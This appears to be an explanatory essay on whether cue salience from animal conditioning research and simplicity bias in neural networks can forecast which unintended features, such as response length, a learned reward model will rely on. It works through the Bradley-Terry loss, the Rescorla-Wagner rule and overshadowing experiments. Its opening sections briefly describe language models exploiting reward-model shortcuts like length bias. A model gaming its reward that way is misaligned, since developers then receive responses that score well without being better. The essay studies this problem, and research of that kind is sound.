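# Cue salience in animal learning and simplicity bias in neural networks as predictors of the shortcuts a learned evaluator absorbs

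## What is a shortcut, and what would it take to predict one?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer during training but is not what the trainer meant the learner to use. Animals and neural networks both pick up shortcuts. Psychologists have found that an animal trained with several cues at once tends to learn most about the most salient one, roughly the one it notices most readily. Machine-learning researchers have found that neural networks tend to fit their training data with the simplest features that work, a tendency called simplicity bias. A learned evaluator is a system trained to judge how good something is. The usual example is a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses. If either finding also holds for learned evaluators, a developer might use it to predict, before training, which unwanted features an evaluator will come to rely on.

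*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an animal laboratory. Rats learned to navigate a complex maze, apparently by telling apart subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. Closer investigation showed that they were navigating by the smell of the paint on the walls, not by sight. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared.

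The story is poorly documented. A footnote in the preprint traces it to something Nicholas Rawlins told one of the co-authors, Felix Wichmann, "some time in the early 1990s", and cites an email of November 2019 as confirmation. The journal version by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues credits only a private communication. Neither version cites a published experiment or gives the number of rats. So the story shouldn't count as evidence, but it is a good illustration. From their own point of view the rats made no mistake, because the smell of the paint predicted the reward exactly as well as its colour did.

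### Cues, outcomes and compounds

Psychologists study this sort of learning mainly through conditioning. Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, an introductory textbook module, describes the classic case: Ivan Pavlov rang a bell and then gave a dog some food, and after enough repetitions the dog salivated at the bell. The food is the unconditioned stimulus, since it makes a dog drool without any training. The bell is the conditioned stimulus, a signal that meant nothing to the dog until Pavlov paired it with food. Many researchers now use the plainer words "cue" for the bell and "outcome" for the food, as *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* does. (A rat in a maze also has to act to get its reward, which makes its case one of operant conditioning, but the same question about cues comes up.)

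An experimenter can also present two cues together, such as a light and a tone, and then deliver the food. The two cues form a compound. Both predict the food equally well, so nothing in the pairings singles out the light or the tone. To find out what the animal has learned, the experimenter must then present each cue alone and compare the responses. Often the animal learns more about the more salient cue, and learns less about the other than it would have if that cue had been trained alone. This effect is known as overshadowing. Painted walls are also a compound, an unplanned one of colour and smell.

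Neural networks routinely learn from compound stimuli. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It used location, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

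As Geirhos and colleagues admit, which of those rules is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that shortcut features still have no agreed formal definition. It proposes comparing features two at a time by looking at what a model does with samples on which the two conflict. This is in effect the psychologist's test with separate cues, and it has the same drawback of needing a trained learner.

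### How a reward model learns from pairs

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the standard way to fit a language model to human preferences as training a reward model on pairwise comparisons and then using it to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The language model can therefore exploit any shortcut in the reward model. The best-known case is length bias, where reward models favour longer responses because they are longer.

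The training data are simple. Each item consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The reward model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is often a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a small extra part on top that turns its reading of a response into a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into a probability. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) writes it in a form equivalent to this:

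$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the loss, $-\log P$, as small as possible on average over the pairs.

Say the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If training widens the gap to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because only the gap enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

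### Why the pairs leave the choice open

Now take a toy reward model with only two features to work with, correctness and length, so that its score is $w_c \times \text{correctness} + w_l \times \text{length}$. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred response is correct and the rejected one wrong, and that the preferred response is also 100 words longer. Count 100 words as one unit of length. The gap in every pair is then $w_c + w_l$, and the loss depends on nothing but that sum. Here are three models with the same sum, together with the probability each one gives to the correct response:

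| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Training pairs | New pair, where the correct response is 100 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

No amount of data of this kind will separate the three. Held-out pairs from the same source won't either, so a model that only measures length would pass the usual accuracy check.

In this toy case, the training procedure determines the split. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss. If both weights start at zero, they grow together and the result is the middle row. Now suppose length is counted in units of 50 words, so that the same difference in length becomes 2 units. The weight on length grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight contributes twice as much to the gap, so length ends up supplying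 four fifths of it. This happens even though the responses and labels are the same as before and only the scale of the length feature has changed.

In real preference data, by contrast, some pairs have a correct response that is also the shorter one, and those pairs count against length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also points out that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward a confident answer that is wrong. Where that happens, a reward model that favours length has correctly fitted faulty labels.

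The choice of pairs also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format and nothing subtle about truthfulness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that when many of the better responses share a trait, such as high detail or a polite tone, the model may give that trait more weight everywhere, even where it is irrelevant. Its example is mathematics, where checking an answer takes symbolic verification and the amount of detail in a solution is an easier substitute. This explanation already assumes that ease matters, since it has the model rely on detail because correctness is hard to compute.

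### Predictivity, ease and reliance

It is easy to run together three quantities here.

Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. If the preferred response is the longer one in 60 of 100 pairs, length has a predictivity of 0.6. Anyone with the dataset can calculate this before training, because it doesn't depend on the learner.

Ease is how readily a given learner can pick up a feature, regardless of how predictive the feature is. Animal researchers call this salience, while Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), writing about networks in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use "availability", meaning how easily a model can extract a feature from its input. They introduced the term because predictivity did not explain which features networks use, and they criticize an earlier notion of feature "strength" for mixing predictivity with availability.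 Ease depends on both the learner and the input. The network that sorted stars and moons by location was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut.

Reliance on a feature is how much the trained learner's output changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. A correlation between scores and length does not establish that the learner relies on length. The toy model in the top row of the table gives the longer response the higher score in every training pair, even though it puts no weight on length. Measuring reliance on length requires making a response longer without making it better or worse, which is difficult because padding can annoy a reader and extra detail can inform one.

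Some reliance on an unintended feature may also be perfectly good statistics. Hermann and colleagues deal with this by comparing the trained model with an optimal classifier, one that makes the best possible use of the two features given how well each predicts the label and how they correlate:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

They could compute the optimal classifier exactly because they generated the data themselves. For a real preference dataset, one would have to approximate it. The subtraction is still the right idea, because it leaves the part that predictivity can't explain.

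### What would count as a prediction

Geirhos and colleagues write that deep neural networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem." On its own, this claim risks being true by definition. If we can only find out which solution was easiest by seeing which one the network learned, no result could contradict the claim. They add that working out which solutions are easy means disentangling the effects of architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. Until someone does that, we can't use the claim to predict which solution a network will learn.

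Salience has the same weakness. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, explain that researchers often treat the learning rate attached to a cue as a free parameter and fit it to the animal's learning curve, so the number describes learning that has already happened. They describe work by Kaye and Pearce in which untrained rats reared up or touched the bulb when a light came on. The strength of this orienting response gives a measure of salience before any food has followed the light. But the response fades when the light comes on repeatedly with no consequence, so measuring salience also reduces it. And untrained rats tend to respond to a sound with different movements, startling or jerking their heads, which makes it hard to compare the salience of a tone and a light.

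An experiment on people comes closer to what is needed because it measured salience separately from learning. *Being in the Know* used pairs of cues that predicted the correct response equally well, but only one cue in each pair was visually highlighted. On separate displays, participants detected targets faster at the highlighted cue's location, which showed that this cue was more salient. When later tested on single cues, participants showed learning for the highlighted cue and almost none for the other. This is a fairly easy case, since the experimenters created the difference in salience themselves and only had to predict which cue people would learn more about.

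Availability and predictivity are harder to separate in a network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how strongly a shortcut correlated with the true label and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose with the correlation. Such a measure partly reflects predictivity, so it might forecast reliance quite well and still add nothing to a simple count of how often the shortcut matches the label in the training pairs.

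So a forecast should meet two conditions. The forecaster must measure ease without looking at what the trained learner ended up using, and the forecast must beat one based on predictivity alone. Length needs particular care because researchers already know that reward models tend to favour it, so a measure of ease chosen because it ranks length highly deserves little credit for doing so.

Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 60% of pairs and the more polite one in 60% of pairs, with length and politeness unrelated. Based on predictivity alone, we would expect the reward model to rely on both equally. If a measure of ease taken beforehand ranks length above politeness, and the trained model does respond more to a change in length than to a comparable change in politeness, then the measure has improved on that prediction. If the figures were instead 80% for length and 55% for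 politeness, the same result would show very little about the value of measuring ease, because the developer could have predicted it by counting the pairs.

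## What do animals learn when a strong and a weak cue appear together?

When Pavlov gave his dogs two cues at once, often only one became a signal for food. In *Classical Conditioning*, the English translation of a 1980 chapter, Eelen (2018) explains that Pavlov related this to a difference in salience, which depended on each cue's intensity and the sense it stimulated.

To demonstrate overshadowing, an experimenter must train at least two groups, one on the weak cue alone and one on the compound, and then test both with the weak cue alone. Training one group on the compound and comparing its responses to the two cues is not enough, because an intense stimulus tends to provoke more responding during the test as well as faster learning during training. The animals could therefore respond more to the strong cue even if they had learned equally much about both.

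### Varying the strength of a cue

Much of the evidence comes from a procedure called conditioned suppression. A rat presses a bar for food at a steady rate. A cue then comes on, for three minutes in one typical arrangement, and ends with a half-second electric shock. Once the rat has learned that the cue signals shock, it presses less while the cue is on. Experimenters divide the number of presses during the cue by the number during the cue plus an equal period just before it. A rat that pressed 40 times before the cue and 10 times during it scores 10/50, or 0.2. A score of 0.5 means the cue had no effect, and a score of 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the cue.

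In *Overshadowing and Stimulus Intensity* (1976), Nicholas Mackintosh gave rats a light and a sound together before a shock and varied the intensity of the cues. How much the rats learned about one cue depended on the strength of the other, with the stronger cue overshadowing the weaker. Overshadowing could also be reciprocal, with each cue reducing what the rats learned about the other.

In one case with pigeons, the competing cue was a light that an experimenter might easily overlook. Jenkins and Harrison found in 1960 that a tone gained little control over pigeons' pecking. They tested this by playing tones of other pitches after training. The more steeply pecking falls off as the pitch moves away from the training tone, the more pitch matters to the bird. Later experimenters trained one group with the pecking key lit, as Jenkins and Harrison had done, and another group in a completely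 dark chamber. Pecking again fell off only gradually in the birds trained with the lit key, but it fell off more steeply in those trained in the dark. The pigeons could evidently learn about the tone when there was no light to learn about instead.

A cue's salience can depend on how much it differs between the rewarded and unrewarded displays, as well as on how bright or loud it is. In *Overshadowing in Operant Conditioning as a Function of Discriminability* (1973), Miles and Jenkins trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that differed in the brightness of a light and in the presence of a tone. The size of the brightness difference varied between groups. The tone gained little control over pecking when the lights were easy to tell apart and much more when they were hard to tell apart, although it was equally loud for every group. Measuring the light in only one display would therefore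 not have revealed its salience.

*Multiple Feature Use in Pigeons' Category Discrimination* reports a similar result with three visual dimensions. When differences on these dimensions were about equally salient, all three gained control over the birds' behaviour, and no dimension consistently dominated across birds. The experimenters then trained the birds on a "polymorphous" category, in which membership depends on several features and no single feature decides it. During this training, control by the three dimensions tended to become even more equal.

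The most famous result in this area is more lopsided and comes from just two pigeons. In *Attention in the Pigeon* (1961), George Reynolds rewarded both birds for pecking at a white triangle on a red background and not for pecking at a white circle on a green one. He then showed them the triangle, the circle and the two colours separately. One bird pecked almost only at red, and the other almost only at the triangle. Both had received the same training and learned the same discrimination, so Reynolds could not have known from their performance up to that point which cue each bird was following.

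No single ranking of shape and colour held for both pigeons, so a forecast based on an average pigeon would have been wrong about at least one of them. Two birds are too few to show how common such a split is.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula that accounts for overshadowing and a good deal else. For each cue present on a trial,

$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta\,\big(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V\big)$$

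The cue's associative strength, $V$, is how strongly it has come to predict the outcome, and $\Delta V$ is the change in $V$ on that trial. The salience of the cue is $\alpha$ and the salience of the outcome is $\beta$. *Discrimination learning with variable stimulus 'salience'* (Treviño, Aguilar-Garnica and colleagues, 2011) gives both a range from 0 to 1. The ceiling $\lambda$ is the most associative strength the outcome can support, and it is zero on a trial without the outcome. $\sum V$ is the total associative strength of all the cues present, including the one being updated.

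The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the cues together led the animal to expect. The animal learns more when the error is larger, and learns nothing when it is zero, however salient the cues are.

For example, a strong cue might have $\alpha\beta = 0.5$ and a weak one $\alpha\beta = 0.1$, with $\lambda$ at 100. Both cues start at zero, so the error on the first trial is 100, and they gain 50 and 10. Their sum is now 60, which leaves an error of 40 for the second trial. They then gain 20 and 4, reaching 70 and 14.

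| Trial | Error at the start | Strong cue afterwards | Weak cue afterwards | Weak cue if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 14 | 19 |
| 3 | 16 | 78 | 15.6 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 65.1 |

On every trial the strong cue gains five times as much as the weak one, so they end up with five sixths and one sixth of the 100. Trained alone, either of them would get to 100, the weak one just more slowly. For two cues that start from zero, the end point is

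$$V_1 = \lambda\,\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}$$

The final split between the cues depends only on the ratio of their saliences. If both cues were half as salient, the animal would learn more slowly, but the split would be the same. The strong cue also ends lower than it would alone, at 83 instead of 100, which fits Mackintosh's reciprocal overshadowing. By the tenth trial there is practically no error left to learn from, so even a thousand more trials would leave the weak cue at 16.7.

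All of this depends on the cues sharing one error. Todd and Holmes (2022) point out in *How common is a common error term?* that this shared error set the model apart from its predecessors. If each cue had its own error, both cues would climb to 100 regardless of salience, and there would be no overshadowing.

Blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered while studying overshadowing, is good independent evidence for a shared error. An animal first learns that one cue, say a light, signals a shock. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and continues the shocks. When tested with the sound alone, the animal shows little or no response, although a shock followed the sound every time. According to the rule, the light is already near 100 when the sound is added, so almost no error is left. Todd and Holmes also review an experiment that found blocking when the outcome was itself a neutral stimulus,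 with no food or shock involved until later. The competition therefore doesn't seem to require a biologically important outcome.

Under the rule, rewarding a cue can even weaken it. If two cues are trained separately until each has a strength of 100, then presented together with the usual reward, their sum is 200, the error is −100, and both lose strength. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) describes an experiment by Rescorla that found this effect, called overexpectation. With the two cues from the table, the strong one would fall to 16.7 and the weak one to 83.3. Salience speeds up losses as much as gains, which matters a lot when the strong cue is also unreliable.

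The rule doesn't fully explain overshadowing, though. Matzel, Shuster and Miller (1987), in *Covariation in conditioned response strength between stimuli trained in compound*, trained thirsty rats with a tone that ended in a shock and a light that was on during the second half of the tone. The tone overshadowed the light. (The tone also started earlier, so salience may not have been its only advantage.) They then extinguished the tone by presenting it without the shock until the rats stopped responding to it. Afterward the rats responded more to the light, even though they had received no further training with it.

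The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce that result, since it changes only the strengths of cues that are present. Gershman proposes that the animal learns about the two cues jointly. After compound training, it has evidence that their strengths add up to 100, but little evidence about how that total is divided. If the tone's strength then turns out to be low, the light's must be higher. Gershman models this with a Kalman filter, a method that tracks how uncertain each estimate is and how errors in the estimates are correlated. If he is right, a weak response to an overshadowed cue doesn't always mean that the animal failed to learn about it.

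Reynolds's birds pose a different problem. If $\alpha$ depended only on the cue, both birds should have divided their learning between red and the triangle in the same proportion. Either the cues' saliences must have differed between the birds, or the birds' attention was closer to all-or-nothing. Treviño and colleagues argue that $\alpha$, which the original model holds constant, depends on the surroundings and on the animal's experience and motivation. In their simulations, stimuli with the same average salience produced different learning curves depending on whether the salience rose or fell during training.

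### When the strong cue is the poorer predictor

So far the two cues have been equally good predictors, and salience has determined which one animals learned. In most natural settings, one cue is also more reliable than the other. Animal researchers call this reliability "validity", which is called "predictivity" in the previous section.

Wagner, Logan and colleagues (1968), in *Stimulus Selection in Animal Discrimination Learning*, showed that an animal's response to a cue depends on how well the accompanying cues predict the outcome. On every trial a light came on together with one of two tones, and the outcome followed on half of the trials. For one group, each tone preceded the outcome half the time, so the tones were no more informative than the light. For the other group, the outcome always followed one tone and never followed the other. When tested with the light alone, the second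 group responded much less, even though the light had preceded the outcome 50% of the time in both groups. The lights and tones were the same for both groups, so their physical salience can't explain the difference.

The rule predicts this result only with an assumption about how much animals learn when the outcome is absent. Suppose all three cues are equally salient and $\beta$ is the same on every trial. Where the tones are informative, the light ends at 33, the good tone at 67 and the bad tone at −33, so that the compounds add up to 100 and 0. Where the tones are uninformative, the light also averages 33, so the rule predicts no difference between the groups. Rescorla and Wagner allowed $\beta$ to be smaller when the outcome does not occur. If it is half as large on those trials, the light averages about 44 with uninformative tones and still ends at 33 with informative ones, which is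 a difference in the right direction.

The rule more easily explains another experiment that Eelen describes. Three groups of animals received cues A and B together, followed by a shock, the same number of times. The first group received nothing else, the second also received B alone without a shock, and the third also received B alone with a shock. Responding to A was strongest in the second group and weakest in the third. With equally salient cues and enough training, the rule predicts this order, giving A a value of 50 in the first group, 100 in the second and 0 in the third.

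Both of these experiments trained animals from scratch, whereas *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969) examined a cue that already controlled behavior. Pigeons saw lights of various wavelengths paired with sounds of various frequencies, and pecking earned a reward at only one combination. The experimenter then fixed either the light or the sound at its rewarded value while the other kept varying. The fixed cue was still present at every reward but no longer helped distinguish rewarded trials from unrewarded ones. In later tests, it had lost much of its control over the birds' pecking. A cue that has gained control can evidently lose it, at least when the cue stops being informative.

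Hall, Dal Martello and colleagues (1977), in *Loss of Control by a Less Valid or by a Less Salient Stimulus*, tested whether a cue that is merely faint loses control in the same way as a less valid one. They first rewarded animals consistently in the presence of an unsalient cue, A, which could gain real control under these conditions. They then rewarded the animals only when A appeared together with another cue, B. They reasoned that A should lose control if salience works in exactly the same way as validity. A did lose control in two experiments with pigeons learning a discrimination and in one on conditioned suppression in rats.

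Taken at face value, the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts a different result. Suppose A has reached 90 by itself, and the animal then receives it with the strong cue from the table. The error is only 10, so over the following trials the strong cue gains about 8 and A gains about 2, finishing at 92. A should have kept its control and blocked the strong cue. The rule can explain why a less valid cue loses control. If reward has followed A only half the time, and B now marks the rewarded trials, then the unrewarded trials with A alone will reduce A's strength.

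So a fixed $\alpha$ is probably not enough. Sosa and Treviño distinguish a cue's unacquired salience, which comes from properties such as intensity and contrast, from the salience it acquires through experience. Good predictors attract more attention over time, as if they had become brighter or louder, and poor predictors lose attention even when they are physically intense. Sosa and Treviño add that less salient cues suffer from the competition however the other cue got its salience. If A loses some of its salience when a more noticeable cue joins it, its loss of control is less puzzling. But changes in salience make it harder to use in a forecast, because the value measured before training won't be the value that applies later.

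### How long can salience win?

Wagner and colleagues varied validity, and Hall and colleagues examined low validity and low salience as separate disadvantages. Neither set of results shows how long a salient but unreliable cue could dominate a faint but perfectly reliable one. That can be calculated from the rule, though the answer isn't obvious.

Use the same two cues, with $\alpha\beta$ at 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that the outcome always follows the compound, but that every compound trial alternates with a trial on which the strong cue appears alone and nothing happens. The weak cue now has a perfect record, and the strong cue is right half the time. For simplicity, let $\beta$ be the same on both kinds of trial. The strengths just after each compound trial are as follows:

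| Compound trials so far | Strong cue, right half the time | Weak cue, always right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 53 | 27 |
| 8 | 41 | 44 |
| 35 | 7 | 90 |

The strong cue is well ahead at first, even though it is a much worse predictor. The weak cue overtakes it on the eighth compound trial and takes nearly thirty more to reach 90. An experimenter would therefore conclude that salience matters more than validity if they stopped after four compound trials, and the opposite if they stopped after 35, and either conclusion would correctly describe the animal at the time of the test.

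If exceptions are rarer, and the strong cue appears alone only once after every ten compound trials, it is right ten times out of eleven. After the first ten compound trials, the cues stand at 83 and 17, as before. One trial with the strong cue alone halves its strength, which creates an error on the next compound trial. Because the strong cue is quick to relearn, it regains five sixths of what it lost, and the weak cue gains the remaining sixth. Each exception therefore permanently removes one twelfth of the strong cue's strength. The weak cue gets ahead only after six exceptions, each followed by ten compound trials, or 76 trials in all, including the first ten. In the alternating schedule, it needed seven exceptions but only 15 trials.

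In this example, how long the strong cue dominates depends mainly on how many times the animal has met it without the outcome, and hardly at all on the total amount of training. The exact numbers come from the chosen saliences and shouldn't be read as predictions about real rats, especially since Hall and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a fixed $\alpha$. But the role of the exceptions is more general. If the strong cue never appears without the weak one, no error arises from which the weak cue could gain, and the strong cue stays at 83 however long training lasts.

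## When does a cue's strength fail to predict what an animal learns?

The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives each cue the same salience whatever outcome follows. If that were right, a cue that overshadows another when food follows would also overshadow it when a shock follows.

A cue's strength often fails to predict what an animal learns. In 1966 Garcia and Koelling let rats drink flavoured water that came with a light and a noise. They then made some of the rats ill, using x-rays or lithium chloride, and gave the others an electric shock. Separate tests of the cues showed that the rats made ill had connected illness with the flavour, while the shocked rats had connected the shock with the light and noise (Weiss and Panlilio, 2015, *Hedonics and the "Selective Associations"*).

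### The same light and tone with food and with shock

Learning about taste and illness is unusual because one pairing can be enough and the illness can come long after the drink, but Foree and LoLordo (1973) found a similar reversal with an ordinary light and tone. They trained hungry pigeons to press a foot treadle during a five-second compound of a red light and a 440-hertz tone. Pressing produced grain for one group and prevented an electric shock for the other. Once the birds pressed reliably, the experimenters presented the light and the tone separately. The birds trained with grain pressed a lot during the light and very little during the tone, while those trained to avoid shock pressed more during the tone than during the light. Ranking the two cues by intensity would therefore have given the wrong prediction for one of the groups.

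The reversal depends on what the birds learned. In *Stimulus-reinforcer interactions in Pavlovian conditioning of pigeons*, Shapiro, Jacobs and LoLordo (1980) found that pigeons pecked at the red light when food followed the compound, and raised their heads and pranced in response to the tone when shock followed it. Control birds, for which the cues did not predict the food or the shock, did not respond differently to the cues, so the reversal can't be explained by shocks simply making pigeons more reactive to sounds.

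Weiss and Panlilio also argue against the rule that light goes with food and sound with shock. In an experiment they ran with Schindler, every rat pressed a lever for food during a compound of tone and light. One group got its food during the compound. In the other group, pressing ended the compound, and food arrived afterwards if the rat stopped pressing. Both groups pressed at about the same rate (13.9 and 12.9 times a minute). When the tone and light were tested separately, the first group made 65.0% of its responses to the light, compared with 39.6% for the second group. Each group had only five rats, but the two groups' scores did not overlap.

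A companion experiment used only shock. During the compound, both groups could postpone shocks by pressing the lever, on the same schedule. For one group the rest of the session was safe, and these rats made almost 80% of their test responses to the tone. For the other group the rest of the session was worse, with unpredictable, unavoidable shocks, and these rats responded almost entirely to the light. Weiss and Panlilio conclude that rats respond mainly to the light when the compound marks a change for the better and mainly to the tone when it marks a change for the worse. They inferred from other studies that the second group preferred the compound, but did not test this directly. Still, the result is a problem for any forecast, because the cues and what happened during them were identical for both groups.

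What an animal learns also depends on its species. Ziegenbalg, Güntürkün and Winklhofer (2025), in *Extremely low frequency magnetic field distracts zebrafish from a visual cognitive task*, mention experiments in which animals became ill after drinking water that was both dyed and flavoured. Quail learned to avoid the colour and ignored the flavour, and rats did the reverse.

### When a strong cue helps a weak one

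Animals can also learn more about a weak cue when it is presented with a stronger one than when it is alone, an effect called potentiation. Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023), in *Category relevance attenuates overshadowing in human predictive learning*, list examples from taste aversion, fear conditioning and spatial learning.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this result, whatever the cues' saliences, if both cues start with no associative strength and the outcome always follows. Under the rule, the companion cue reduces the prediction error, so the weak cue gains less than it would alone. A prediction based on exact knowledge of both saliences could therefore still get the direction of the effect wrong.

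Timing may be part of the explanation. *Modeling Spatial and Temporal Contiguities in the Overshadowing Effect of Learning* (Amirali, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned that their action produced an outcome. An extra signal between the action and the outcome impaired learning when the outcome came quickly and improved it when the outcome came late. The paper also reports that Herrera and colleagues (2022) found overshadowing only when cues and outcomes were close together in time or space.

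### Experience changes salience

If a rat hears a tone many times and nothing follows, it is later slow to learn that the tone signals food, even though it hears the tone perfectly well. Because of this effect, called latent inhibition, the same cue can start out with different salience for two animals in the same experiment if their past exposure to it differs.

How much earlier exposure to a cue slows learning can depend on what the cue later signals. Sosa and Treviño describe an experiment in which Killcross and Balleine presented a cue, without consequence, to rats that were either hungry or thirsty. Rats exposed to the cue while hungry were slower to learn that it signalled food, and rats exposed to it while thirsty were slower to learn that it signalled water.

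In a theory that Mackintosh published in 1975, the salience of a cue changes according to how well that cue predicts the outcome compared with the other cues present. For two cues, A and B,

$$\alpha_A \text{ rises if } |\lambda - V_A| < |\lambda - V_B|, \qquad \alpha_A \text{ falls if } |\lambda - V_A| > |\lambda - V_B|$$

In the earlier example, the strong cue stood at 50 after the first trial and the weak one at 10, leaving separate errors of 50 and 90. On Mackintosh's theory, the strong cue would then gain salience and the weak one would lose it, although the outcome had followed both cues every time. A small initial advantage can therefore grow, making the final split more uneven than the initial saliences imply.

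Training with some cues can also lead an animal to attend to new cues of the same kind. Mackintosh and Little (1969) trained some pigeons to distinguish colours and others to distinguish the angles of lines. When all the pigeons then had to learn about new colours, those first trained on colours learned faster.

Alcalá and colleagues looked for the same effect on overshadowing in people. Participants imagined a machine that gave electric shocks and learned which signs on it predicted a shock. The signs were coloured squares, Chinese characters, or a character on top of a coloured square. Nobody in the analysis could read Chinese. Before the main task, one group practised with signs on which only the colour mattered, another with signs on which only the character mattered, and a third with signs on which both mattered. The main task then used new colours and new characters, some alone and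 some in compounds. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely each sign was to lead to a shock.

The experimenters measured overshadowing by subtracting the rating of a cue trained in a compound from that of a similar cue trained alone. After practice in which colours were relevant, overshadowing was 6.6 points for colours and 21.3 for characters. After practice in which characters were relevant, it was 29.0 for colours and 5.4 for characters. For people who had needed both during practice, it was more than 20 points for each.

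These differences probably overstate what practice does to people in general. Alcalá and colleagues analysed only participants who said afterwards that they had used the rule their practice favoured. That left out a quarter of the colour group and 39% of the character group. (The paper is also inconsistent about the exact number of people in these two groups.)

Theories disagree about which experiences raise salience. Mackintosh has it rise for reliable predictors, whereas in a theory by Pearce and Hall it follows recent surprise, so a cue should lose salience once its outcome becomes predictable. Sosa and Treviño favour a model by Esber and Haselgrove, which combines three terms:

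$$\alpha = \varphi + \varepsilon - kP$$

Here $\varphi$ is the salience a cue has because of its physical properties, and $\varepsilon$ is the salience it has gained by predicting important events, including the absence of an expected event. $P$ is how well the surroundings predict the cue, and $k$ sets how much $P$ matters. Someone who has measured the cue but knows nothing of the animal's past can determine only $\varphi$.

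Knowing every cue an animal has met may not be enough to predict what it learns, because the order in which it met them can also matter. The same review describes an experiment by Treviño and colleagues in which two groups of mice learned to find a hidden platform from identical sets of visual cues. One group began with pairs that were easy to tell apart and moved to hard ones, and the other went from hard to easy. The hard-to-easy group reached a higher peak performance but was at chance on the hardest pairs, which the easy-to-hard group could tell apart.

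### Can salience explain anything if we infer it from the winner?

If salience varies with outcome, species and history, almost any result will fit some set of saliences. When a pigeon learns about a red light rather than a tone, a researcher can explain the result by saying the light was more salient, but could have said the same of the tone if the pigeon had learned about that instead.

One can run the Rescorla-Wagner formula for the final split of associative strength between two cues backwards, inferring the ratio of their saliences from any result. If the cues end at 20 and 80, for example, the inferred ratio is 1 to 4. Because every split yields some ratio, no split can count against the rule when saliences are inferred this way.

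Sosa and Treviño report that Maes and colleagues failed to find blocking in 15 experiments with rodents. Soto replied that established theories could explain most of the failures, partly because tones tend to be inherently more salient than lights for rodents. Tones may have been more salient in some of the experiments, but this can't be true in general, because rats working for food can learn more about a light than a tone. To know whether salience explains a particular failure, we would need to measure it for those cues and that outcome, independently of the failure.

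A salience fitted to one experiment can still predict something if the same value has to fit a second. Suppose cues A and B end with strengths in the ratio 5 to 1, and B and C, in other animals, in the ratio 2 to 1. If salience is a fixed number, A and C should end in the ratio 10 to 1, which could easily turn out to be false. Fitting new saliences to every experiment removes this test.

### Measuring how fast animals learn each cue alone

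The most obvious independent measure of a cue's salience is how fast animals learn about it when it is trained alone, and these speeds can be used to forecast what animals will learn from a compound. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a single feature in a pre-trained network, follow the same idea. In the earlier example, an experimenter could calculate both saliences from the single-cue learning curves and predict the five-to-one split without training any animals on the compound.

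Shapiro and colleagues trained extra groups of pigeons on each cue alone. The red light became an effective signal for food and the tone did not, while for shock the reverse was true. In both cases, the effective cue was also the one that dominated in the compound. Training each cue alone can therefore predict the dominant cue even when associations are selective, as long as the experimenter uses the same outcome in both tests. The test is crude, though, because if pigeons can't learn that the tone signals food even when it comes alone, competition is hardly needed to explain why they don't learn about it in a compound.

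The zebrafish study tested a more genuine forecast. Earlier work had found that a visual cue was clearly more effective than a magnetic one for teaching zebrafish to avoid a shock, so Ziegenbalg and colleagues expected a light to dominate when they combined it with an oscillating magnetic field. Eight fish learned to swim to the other compartment when the two cues came on together. Each also did so on more than two thirds of the trials with the light alone. With the magnetic field alone, seven swam across no more often than their spontaneous swimming would explain, and the eighth responded on only 4 of 16 trials.

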